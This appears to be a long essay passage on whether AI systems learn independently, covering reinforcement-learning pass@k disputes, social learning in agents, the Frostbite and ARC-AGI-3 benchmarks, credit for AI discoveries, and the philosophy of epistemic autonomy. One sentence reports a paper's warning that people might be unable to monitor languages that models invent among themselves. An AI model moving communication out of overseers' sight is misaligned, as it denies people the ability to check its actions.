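Reinforcement learning may only make a model solve problems more often that it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

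One attempt cannot distinguish a problem that a model never solves from one that it solves rarely. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably fail on its first try, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. As in tests for latent solutions, one success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

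Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

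Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

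Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models solved. Of these hard AIME questions, they could judge six for each model, and they found valid reasoning on five for the base model and four for the trained model. These numbers are small, but the coding results support them, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the tests.

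Xumeng Wen and colleagues disagreed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that by this measure the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME questions even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how accurate its judgements were.

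Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, however, the range of problems the model could solve did not grow, or even shrank, as in the results Yue and colleagues had reported.

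*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, here by following a curriculum. The order of problems might matter because a model can hardly begin to learn from a problem it almost never solves. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one group of 16 answers in 625 will contain a success. Practice on easier problems of the same kind could raise that chance until the model can learn from the harder one.

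The two sides partly disagree about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues accept that enough random text would eventually contain a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant game by luck, but that wouldn't mean it already knew how to play. Reinforcement learning can clearly take a learner far beyond its starting point in Go. With language models, the evidence suggests that short training runs mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and that longer and more varied runs can sometimes add new ones. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their results may not apply to the much larger runs companies have carried out since.

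Making an ability reliable also matters more than this dispute suggests. Someone who gets a proof right once in a hundred attempts, and cannot tell which attempt it was, does not really know how to prove the theorem. If an archer who hits the target once in a hundred shots practices until she hits it reliably, we would still say that practice taught her to shoot, even though she could already make the right movement.

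### Learning from a demonstrator

Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Guo and colleagues trained one model with 32 billion parameters through practice, using reinforcement learning, and another of the same size on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a further development of R1-Zero. The distilled model did better on every test. Like people, models can learn more from a knowledgeable source than from practice alone.

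In distillation, engineers choose the source and make the model copy it. Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind wanted agents to learn from others on their own initiative (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). Their agents moved around simulated landscapes and earned rewards by passing through coloured spheres in the right order. The agents weren't told the order, which changed from task to task, but sometimes a demonstrator that knew it was present. They earned nothing for following the demonstrator, though doing so was often the easiest way to find the order. The demonstrator disappeared at times, so agents did better if they remembered the route.

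After training, an agent could follow a demonstrator through an unfamiliar landscape and keep repeating the route after the demonstrator left. It could do this even with a human demonstrator, though it had never trained with one. The researchers used no recordings of human play, but they wrote the demonstrator's program and added a training objective that made agents track the demonstrator's position.

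In a small, empty world, agents first learned to follow a demonstrator, then to remember what it had shown them, and finally to find the order without it. Like Rogers's snerdwumps, they had less reason to copy when they could easily find things out for themselves.

In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that faithful imitation can emerge from ordinary trial-and-error learning in the right environment, whether actions are copied as part of a ritual or to get something done. Results from Bhoopchand's agents support the general idea, which is close to Heyes's view, but they do not show how human infants learn to imitate. Copying a route, as the agents did, is also much easier than matching someone else's facial expression.

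Nothing accumulated in this experiment, because the agents only had to preserve what the demonstrator knew.

### Generations of agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether agents could also improve on what they learned. Each new generation could observe an agent from the previous one and explore for itself. The tasks included working out a hidden sequence and finding a short route between several places.

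In the version of the experiment that Cook and colleagues compare to accumulating knowledge, agents kept the same network weights and passed on only what they had found out during a task. In the version they compare to accumulating skill, each generation trained new networks. In both versions, later generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Improvement depended on balancing learning from others with learning alone, much as it did in Boyd and Richerson's models of culture.

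This comparison is fairer than many human experiments, in which a group puts in more hours than an individual, because total experience was equal. The results also meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four requirements for cumulative culture. But the tasks had best possible solutions, and an agent that found one could not improve further. In this respect, the agents resemble homing pigeons finding shorter routes more than people developing medicine. An agent that did worse within a fixed amount of experience might also still have found the solution alone if given more.

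*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies social learning to language models by training them in conversations designed to teach. The aim is for a model to get better at using a teacher's feedback, rather than just learn the answers to particular problems.

*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) simulated populations whose members combined items to make new ones. Some agents could guess which combinations were worth trying from what they knew about how items were related. Populations with both this ability and social learning built up about twice as many successful recipes as those with social learning alone. Learning from other agents' recipes improved the guesses, because it gave each agent more examples of which items go together. This suggests that understanding can speed up accumulation even if, as the wheel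 experiments suggested, some improvement is possible without it.

### Populations of language-model agents

In the newest experiments, many agents interact, and they are often language models that can already talk and plan. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live in a simulated world with limited resources and can leave artefacts for others to use. They built on earlier artefacts, forming long lineages, and set up institutions and rules, but only when environmental pressure, cognitive limits and shared artefacts reinforced each other. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The paper concludes that more agents, more intelligence or more creativity would not be enough on their own.

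*TerraLingua* describes the result as cumulative culture. As in human culture, agents kept building on what others had left behind. However, building on an artefact does not always improve it. For example, a rulebook can get longer every year without becoming more useful. A long lineage counts as cumulative in Mesoudi and Thornton's sense only if later versions work better.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that strong language models working together developed new languages, and that weaker models could learn some of these languages but not construct one. Similarly, the bees and chimpanzees that learned to open puzzle boxes had failed to invent the skill themselves. But a weak model learning from a strong one shows only that the two differ in ability. For the languages to accumulate as human culture does, successive models would have to keep improving them until even the strongest model could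 not have devised the result alone. The paper claims only that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative cultural evolution. It also warns that people might be unable to monitor such languages.

The agents in *GlossoGen* already knew human languages, unlike the deaf children who invented home sign. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) avoids this problem by training populations of neural networks to communicate without any human language. The networks developed shared conventions, somewhat as the Nicaraguan children did when they began to meet at school. But a population can agree on a convention without improving it, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road even if neither side is better.

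Language-model agents start with so much human culture that it is especially hard to show they have accumulated something new. An institution that seems to emerge in a simulated village may have been described in the model's pretraining data. Experiments with human participants have the same problem. Researchers could partly control for it by comparing the population with a single agent that has the same starting model and as much computation as the whole population combined. If the single agent produced equally good artefacts, the experiment would show that agents can share work, but not that they need each other to produce work of that quality.

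## How do tests and discovery claims count the knowledge an AI system inherits?

A learner's prior knowledge can distort tests much simpler than a simulated village. In 2017, cognitive scientists disagreed about how to count this knowledge in the 1983 Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding hazards such as polar bears.

### The Frostbite debate

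In *Building machines that learn and think like people*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) used the game to show how quickly people learn. They compared a professional game tester with the deep Q-network (DQN), a program trained by reinforcement learning on the screen's pixels and the score. The tester had practised for about two hours. The DQN practised for about 924 hours and still scored less than 10% as much.

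These machine scores are out of date. Lake and colleagues mentioned a newer version that reached 172% of the tester's score, although it was still at 8% after 100 hours of play. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues wrote in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) that machines had surpassed human experts at many classic video games but needed vast amounts of experience. In the same year, Weirui Ye and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that their program beat the human benchmark on average across 26 games after two hours of play on each.

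How Lake and colleagues counted experience is still relevant because the two hours include only the tester's time on Frostbite. The tester had also spent a lifetime learning to see, use controls and play other games. Lake and colleagues knew this, and attributed how quickly people learn to "start-up software", such as expecting objects to persist and other creatures to have goals. They left open whether people are born with this knowledge or learn it early.

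Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that the DQN started from scratch on every game, whereas people build on what they learned before. They thought an adult's start-up software could itself have come from general learning, including feedback from teachers. If so, some of the tester's advantage came from other people, and comparing hours spent on one game leaves out that contribution.

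Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argued in *Avoiding frostbite*, a commentary published with the article by Lake and colleagues, that learning from others deserved much more attention. They began with King William Island, where Franklin's crew died and Amundsen learned from the Netsilik. They then had 20 people play Frostbite for five minutes. The ten who first read a short description of the game averaged 2,440 points, and the other ten averaged 1,333. With groups this small, one good player makes a big difference to the average, and the top scorer among those who read the description got 7,720.

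Lake and colleagues had already relied on social learning in their informal test. Two of them watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the tester's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. In their reply to the commentaries, they agreed that learning from others was essential to human thinking and largely missing from their proposal.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017). Some players read the original manual before starting. Others watched an 86-second recording of a game that ranked at the 79th percentile of the games played in an earlier round. Another group played a version in which the birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred. The table shows how they did in their first game.

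| Condition | Players | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Reading the manual and watching a recording both helped a lot. The manual may have helped more, but the two confidence intervals overlap. Tsividis and colleagues took the manual's success as a hint that players were building a mental model of the game rather than copying someone's moves. This is reasonable for the players who read the manual, since they had no moves to copy, but those who watched a recording could have been copying.

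Blurring had no effect, which suggests that knowing about real birds and fish helps little in Frostbite. But players could still recognise the water, ice floes and igloos, so they could still use some of what they knew about the objects on the screen.

Teaching raised players' scores by roughly 1,000 points, about as much as five minutes of ordinary play. Some players with no instruction reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. Playing Frostbite well is therefore a latent solution for people who have grown up with computers, and teaching only helps them reach it sooner. The experiments support Tessler and colleagues' claim that people learn faster from others. They do not test the stronger claim that people learn things from others that nobody could discover alone in a lifetime. That claim depends on evidence like the seal hunt.

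### Limiting the number of words

Researchers can limit what they give a learner instead of trying to estimate what it already knows. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, does this for language models. Its two standard tracks have limits of 100 million and 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The 2026 competition also has a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

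By about age thirteen, a child has heard up to about 100 million words, which is also the larger BabyLM limit. DeepSeek's model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so this is roughly 100,000 times as many words. At the same rate, a child would need more than a million years to hear that many.

The competition has a practical aim, to train models on less data, and a scientific one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that experiments on a model are more likely to apply to people if the model learned under similar conditions. A researcher can remove a certain kind of sentence from a model's training text and see whether the model still learns a rule of grammar, an experiment nobody could run on a child.

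BabyLM limits the amount of text, but models still benefit from human knowledge in other ways. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through the text ten times with unlimited computation. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words, counting repetitions. The text has not always resembled what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first edition's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. One optional track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, which may have learned from trillions of words.

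People also compete to improve the models' design. The 2025 competition ranked models separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled people. The winner of the language-task ranking in the 10-million-word track, AMLM hard decay, learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Its engineers could try many designs and keep the best. Evolution also shaped the design of a child's brain through a long selection process, but not by testing it on a grammar benchmark. Winning the competition therefore shows what a well-designed learner can do with 10 million words, but not that it learns as children do or as well as they do.

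All the words in these BabyLM tracks come from people or from models trained on people's words, so a BabyLM model is as much a social learner as a larger one. The competition is therefore a good way to measure how much a system needs from others, but it provides little evidence about whether the system could learn without them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 limits what the system is told about the task. It consists of 135 simple games, 110 of them private, played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and has to work out what these do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the official prompt, which tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply.

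The designers meant the games to require only basic priors, as the earlier ARC puzzles did. For these games, the priors include that things fall and that some things pursue goals. The designers used no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked for novelty by testing whether one short program could solve two of the games, which would mean the two were probably too similar.

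The scoring rewards players for learning from few attempts. For each level a system completes, it earns:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If a good human player needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a system from earning much extra by using fewer actions than the human. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score.

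A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so the Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that everyone can. As in tests for latent solutions, a couple of successes are enough to show that people can work something out. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The table shows how quickly scores rose and how much they depended on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and instructions. The GPT-5.6 Sol row uses the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so its scores are comparable only with each other.

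| Model, 2026 | Games | Standard conditions | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | private | 0.50% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5, July | private | 30.16% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The July score for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

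### Does the harness belong to the system?

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

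OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning behind it, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest parts of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Astra's results on the private games support its complaint. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

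The harness's memory features contain no information about the games. They let the model keep more of what it has found out for itself, so the gap mainly measures how much a learner loses when it forgets its own reasoning. It doesn't show that the harness supplied more than a third of the knowledge behind Astra's 99.9%.

Other harnesses do contain human knowledge about the task. ARC Prize built one to demonstrate this, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists this "Human Intelligence Harness" with a score of 95.3% on the public games. Performance on unfamiliar games can help tell the two kinds of harness apart. In one test, researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on a different game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper took such uneven results as evidence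 that the researchers had supplied strategies suited to particular games. Astra's memory features, by contrast, raised its score to nearly 100% across the private set.

This method can fail. An instruction in the harness to change one thing at a time and record the result would probably help the model with many unfamiliar games, but it would still pass on a lesson that people had learned.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so its score is the one to use for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including TNW's own, for setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter score seems fairer, since nobody erased the human testers'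 thoughts after each move. A person's memory is part of the person even though it is a product of evolution, and it would be odd to treat a model's memory differently just because engineers designed it.

### What ARC-AGI-3 does not count

With the Provider Adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so it needed less experience of the games than people did. But Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by both priors and experience, and the score counts only experience.

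The designers tried to make other knowledge useless, so that leaving it out would not matter. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they did not fully succeed. The researchers recorded 64 people talking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 of their successful playthroughs with 119 by language models using various harnesses. People drew analogies with something outside the game in 25.7% of playthroughs, and the models did so in 21.8%. One person mistook an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then realised the mistake. One model recognised a similarity to peg solitaire, and another to the puzzle Lights Out.

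These percentages are probably too low, because neither people nor models report every thought. The percentages also don't measure how much the analogies helped. The Mario player's guess was wrong, and a wrong guess can waste moves. But both groups also correctly identified some rules before seeing them operate. People did this for 4% of the rules the researchers could check, and five combinations of model and harness did it for 7% to 11%. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests should include rules that contradict what players expect.

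Keeping games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer could still train it on a huge number of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC's numbers for colours, though its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Nobody has shown that Astra was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but people outside OpenAI cannot easily rule it out.

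In the Frostbite comparison, the person had a lifetime of learning that the researchers did not count, while the DQN started with almost no prior knowledge. The person playing ARC-AGI-3 has a similar lifetime of learning, but the model has now already been trained on more text than anyone could read. In both cases, the learner that needed less practice had prior knowledge that was not counted. Counting only practice is still useful for finding out how quickly a system will adapt to a new job, but it cannot show that one learner is more independent than another.

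### Who discovered the enzyme system?

There is no agreed way to divide the credit for a scientific discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

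Both statements could be true, because a system that draws a new conclusion from other people's findings has helped discover it, though not alone. How much Claude contributed depends mostly on what the group's findings included. If they included the main result, Claude at most repeated or confirmed it. If they included only measurements, and Claude was the first to see what the measurements meant, it did something that scientists often get credit for. Claude might also have reached the result without using the findings.

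By Turing's standard, a teacher can claim only the results he communicated to his pupil. What Claude had learned about biochemistry from textbooks and articles therefore does not count against it, just as a degree does not count against a chemist. But four years of findings about the specific system in question might count against it.

Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, so the group's earlier work would not by itself show that Claude depended on it. Sharing the findings makes independence harder to establish, but how and when they were shared also matters. A conversation does not change a chatbot's weights, so findings typed into one conversation would reach another only if somebody passed them on, for example by including them in later training or giving the model access to earlier conversations.

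A dated record of everything Claude received would settle much of this. Anthropic could also run the same model several times without the group's findings to see whether it reached the same result. One success would show that the model did not need the findings, provided they were not in its training data either. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence that it did need them, for the same reason as with chimpanzees and puzzle boxes.

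### Open problems and borrowed questions

A test can avoid this kind of dispute by using problems that nobody has solved. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath Erdős, which uses problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that had no known solution. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found, and mathematicians can check a proof without having found one themselves.

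However, it can be hard to establish that no solution has been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but the model was searching what people already knew.

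Even when a solution is new, the problem comes from someone else. Erdős was famous for posing problems that were hard but not hopeless, and a mathematician who tackles one benefits from his judgement about what is worth trying. Human mathematicians get credit for solving other people's problems, but an AI system that solves a problem it was given has not shown that it could have found a good one itself.

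Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also gave AI agents questions that people had chosen. The questions came from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up published answers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

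The agents therefore failed even though other people had done part of the work by choosing the questions. Two papers are too few to show what such agents can do in general, and newer models may do better. The authors' judgement is also harder to check than a proof. They knew the subject better than almost anyone, but they had already answered the questions their own way and might have undervalued a different approach. Assessments by judges who did not know which results came from the agents would have been stronger evidence.

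## Which definition of independent learning also fits humans?

A definition that treats reliance on human knowledge as a failing leads to an odd result when one applies it to people:

1. A learner is independent only if it does not rely on knowledge that others supplied.
2. Human experts rely on knowledge that others supplied.
3. So human experts are not independent learners.

The second premise is hard to deny, since seal hunters, laser builders and particle physicists all needed what other people knew. The argument is valid, so anyone who keeps the first premise has to accept the conclusion and look for independent learners elsewhere, such as among animals or infants. The alternative to keeping that premise is to define independence by who controls the learning, whatever its source, or to attribute independence to communities instead of individuals.

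The argument shows that a critic who wants to contrast language models with people has to do more than point out that the models learned from people. It does not show that both depend on others to the same extent.

### Animals and infants as the standard

Sutton came close to accepting the conclusion when he dismissed school as an exception and pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without it. If the standard is how squirrels and infants learn, it doesn't matter that a physicist wouldn't meet it.

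A creature can get none of its knowledge from others and still be a poor learner. The sphex wasp follows an evolved plan that no other wasp taught her, and she never learns that her repeated checks are pointless. People who relied only on themselves would do badly too. Hardwig wrote that if he pursued epistemic autonomy on every subject, his beliefs would be "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* replies that he is describing a "Maverick", whose isolation should not be mistaken for autonomy.

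Animals and infants do not always meet the standard either. Rats follow other rats' scent marks, and Aka adults teach infants as young as 12 months. A researcher would therefore have to use particular skills, such as balance, rather than whole learners as examples of independent learning. Such examples may be enough for an engineer who wants a robot to cross rough ground, but they do not help someone who wants a machine to practise medicine, because animals and infants do not learn medicine.

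### Five definitions, six learners

The table applies the five AI definitions to six learners. From left to right, the columns follow Russell and Norvig, Silver and Sutton, Chollet, Dupoux and colleagues, and Gopnik and her co-authors. The answers are inferences from what each definition requires, and some are debatable.

| Learner | Relies little on its designer's knowledge | Learns mostly from its own experience | Learns a lot from a little | Controls its own learning | Finds out what is true |
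|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant learning to walk | yes, apart from what evolution supplied | yes | unknown | yes | yes |
| Arctic seal hunter | yes | partly | depends how much his elders left him to work out | mostly | partly |
| Research mathematician | yes | partly | depends how far her results go beyond her training | mostly | yes, for her own proofs |
| AlphaGo Zero | mostly | yes | no | no | yes, within Go |
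| Language model during reinforcement learning | depends when its life begins | only in its practice | probably not | no | yes, where software can check |
| Same model after release, with fixed weights | depends when its life begins | only within a session | sometimes, if one ignores pretraining | only what it looks up | sometimes |

The seal hunter could hardly have learned to hunt without help, but he passes the first test because his elders did not design him. He does less well in the second column. An elder who answers his questions is responding to something he did, but the harpoon and the method of using it would have been the same regardless. The mathematician's textbooks count against her for the same reason.

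AlphaGo Zero clearly learned from its own experience, since it used no human games, but it clearly did not control its learning. Engineers chose what it would play, how it would train and when it would stop. A girl who decides to take up the violin is in the opposite position, because she chooses what to learn but at first learns nearly all of it from her teacher.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to infants. An infant learning to walk takes thousands of steps a day for months, and nobody can measure that practice and evolution's contribution in the same units. Released models do surprisingly well by this definition, judging by results like GPT-6 Astra's on unfamiliar games, but only if we leave out their training.

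Only two definitions come close to counting all three humans as independent learners: Russell and Norvig's, and the one based on control. Russell and Norvig's ignores what people learn from each other, so it would classify a man who believed everything he heard the same way. The definition based on control is more informative because it separates the people from the machines fairly well without treating having had a teacher as a failing. But it doesn't settle how much control someone keeps when she takes another person's word for something, which philosophers have debated for longer than AI researchers have.

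### Taking someone's word

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker described a supposed ideal of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes this alongside a similar description by Linda Zagzebski, whose autonomous person demands proof she can check with her own faculties. Such a person would satisfy the first premise, but neither philosopher recommends living this way.

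In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), Fricker set conditions for trusting a speaker. The speaker has to be sincere and much better placed to know the answer, and the listener has to recognise both and know of no significant testimony to the contrary. A patient who believes a radiologist about a shadow on her lung can meet these conditions without checking the claim herself, though she still has to judge who should check it.

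Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, goes further and argues that governing oneself can lead to believing an authority. She starts from the fact that people cannot show that their own senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so they have to trust themselves. Since other people have much the same faculties, it would be inconsistent to trust only one's own. Another person's belief is therefore always some reason to share it, though often a weak one. A person can treat somebody as an authority if she conscientiously judges either that believing him is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection.

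Zagzebski adds that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons rather than add to them. She calls this pre-emption and takes it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A made-up case shows its appeal. A doctor can tell from an X-ray whether a bone is broken 90% of the time, her patient can tell 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 X-rays in 100, and the doctor will be right about 27 of those. If the patient always sides with the doctor, she will be right 90% of the time. If she instead trusts her own judgment in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 80% of the time.

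The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that the patient can also suspend judgement. If she does so whenever she and the doctor disagree, she gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski grants that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones might reasonably suspend judgement more often, but points out that the doctor can suspend judgement too.

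The same numbers raise a doubt about pre-emption. The doctor is right 95% of the time when the patient agrees with her and only 79% of the time when the patient disagrees, so the patient's own reading is still useful evidence even once the doctor's is known. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also argues that replacing all of one's reasons has problematic results. Another critic, Trent Dougherty, doubts that people can do this at all.

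In *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, Fricker rejects an argument from self-trust to trust in other people, made by Richard Foley and others. She says that people have to establish by observation whom to trust and when. This is a sensible rule for adults choosing a doctor, but it is hard to see how a small child could follow it, because she learns a good deal of her language from her parents before she can assess them.

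Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, would replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence". He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", which they define as refusing, in the right way and at the right time, to listen. In practice, this often requires listening respectfully. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is nearly as bad a name for a virtue that consists mostly of thinking with other people and deferring to them. He worries that the name encourages people to "do your own research" and end up repeating misinformation.

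Heather Battaly, from whom Levy takes the new term, thinks people need both virtues because a person can fail at one without failing at the other. For example, someone with a firm belief about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere is thinking too independently, but deferring to others would not help, since nobody knows. Their disagreement is partly about names, since both think a good thinker relies on others and has to judge when to do so. Levy's complaint also applies to "autonomous learning" in AI, which Dupoux and colleagues use to include imitation and following instructions. Few readers would guess that from the name.

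### Do children judge their teachers?

If thinking for oneself includes judging whom to believe, it matters how early people can do this. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They argue that people rely so heavily on communication that communicating would stop being worthwhile without this protection.

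Experiments by the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris gave this idea some support. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the usual procedure. A child listens to two people naming familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. When the two then offer new information, preschoolers prefer to accept it from the one who was right. Koenig, Harris and Fabrice Clément also found that most four-year-olds ignored even the reliable speaker if she contradicted what they had seen, while three-year-olds were less selective (*The Ontogenesis of Trust*, 2004).

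In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one had been right, older children were more likely to side with the hesitant speaker.

A child can only keep such a record about things she already knows. She will notice if an adult calls a ball a shoe, but not if he is wrong about which roots are poisonous. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) tested what children do without a record by having 225 children aged 4 to 11 choose between a speaker who said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" and one who said that a dibleur is a bird. Even the youngest preferred to learn from the second speaker, although nothing showed that she was right, and they switched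 to the first only if the second's claims were clearly false. This is a reasonable way to choose between strangers, but a liar could exploit it by inventing plenty of detail.

### When teaching narrows what children try

Trusting a good teacher can also make a child explore less. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave preschoolers a toy that did several things. Children who were deliberately taught one function by an adult played almost exclusively with that function. The others explored more widely, including those who saw an adult break off her demonstration or seem to find the function by accident. MIT News reports that children also explored less after watching an adult teach another child.

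The children may have been reasoning well. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak. A teacher who knew of another function would probably show it, say nine times out of ten. If she shows only the squeaker, the chance of another function falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. Someone who found the squeaker by accident would show only that in either case, so the chance stays at 50%.

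Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested whether the narrowing comes from teaching in general or from being shown what to do. They gave a toy with four functions to 148 Hungarian preschoolers. In some groups an adult demonstrated a function, and in the others the child found one herself. The adult then either said "This is how this toy can be played with!" or made a remark with no information about how to play with it. Children who saw the demonstration and were told this was how to play with the toy tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.2 in the other three groups. So the adult's statement narrowed play much less when the child had found the function herself than when the adult had demonstrated it.

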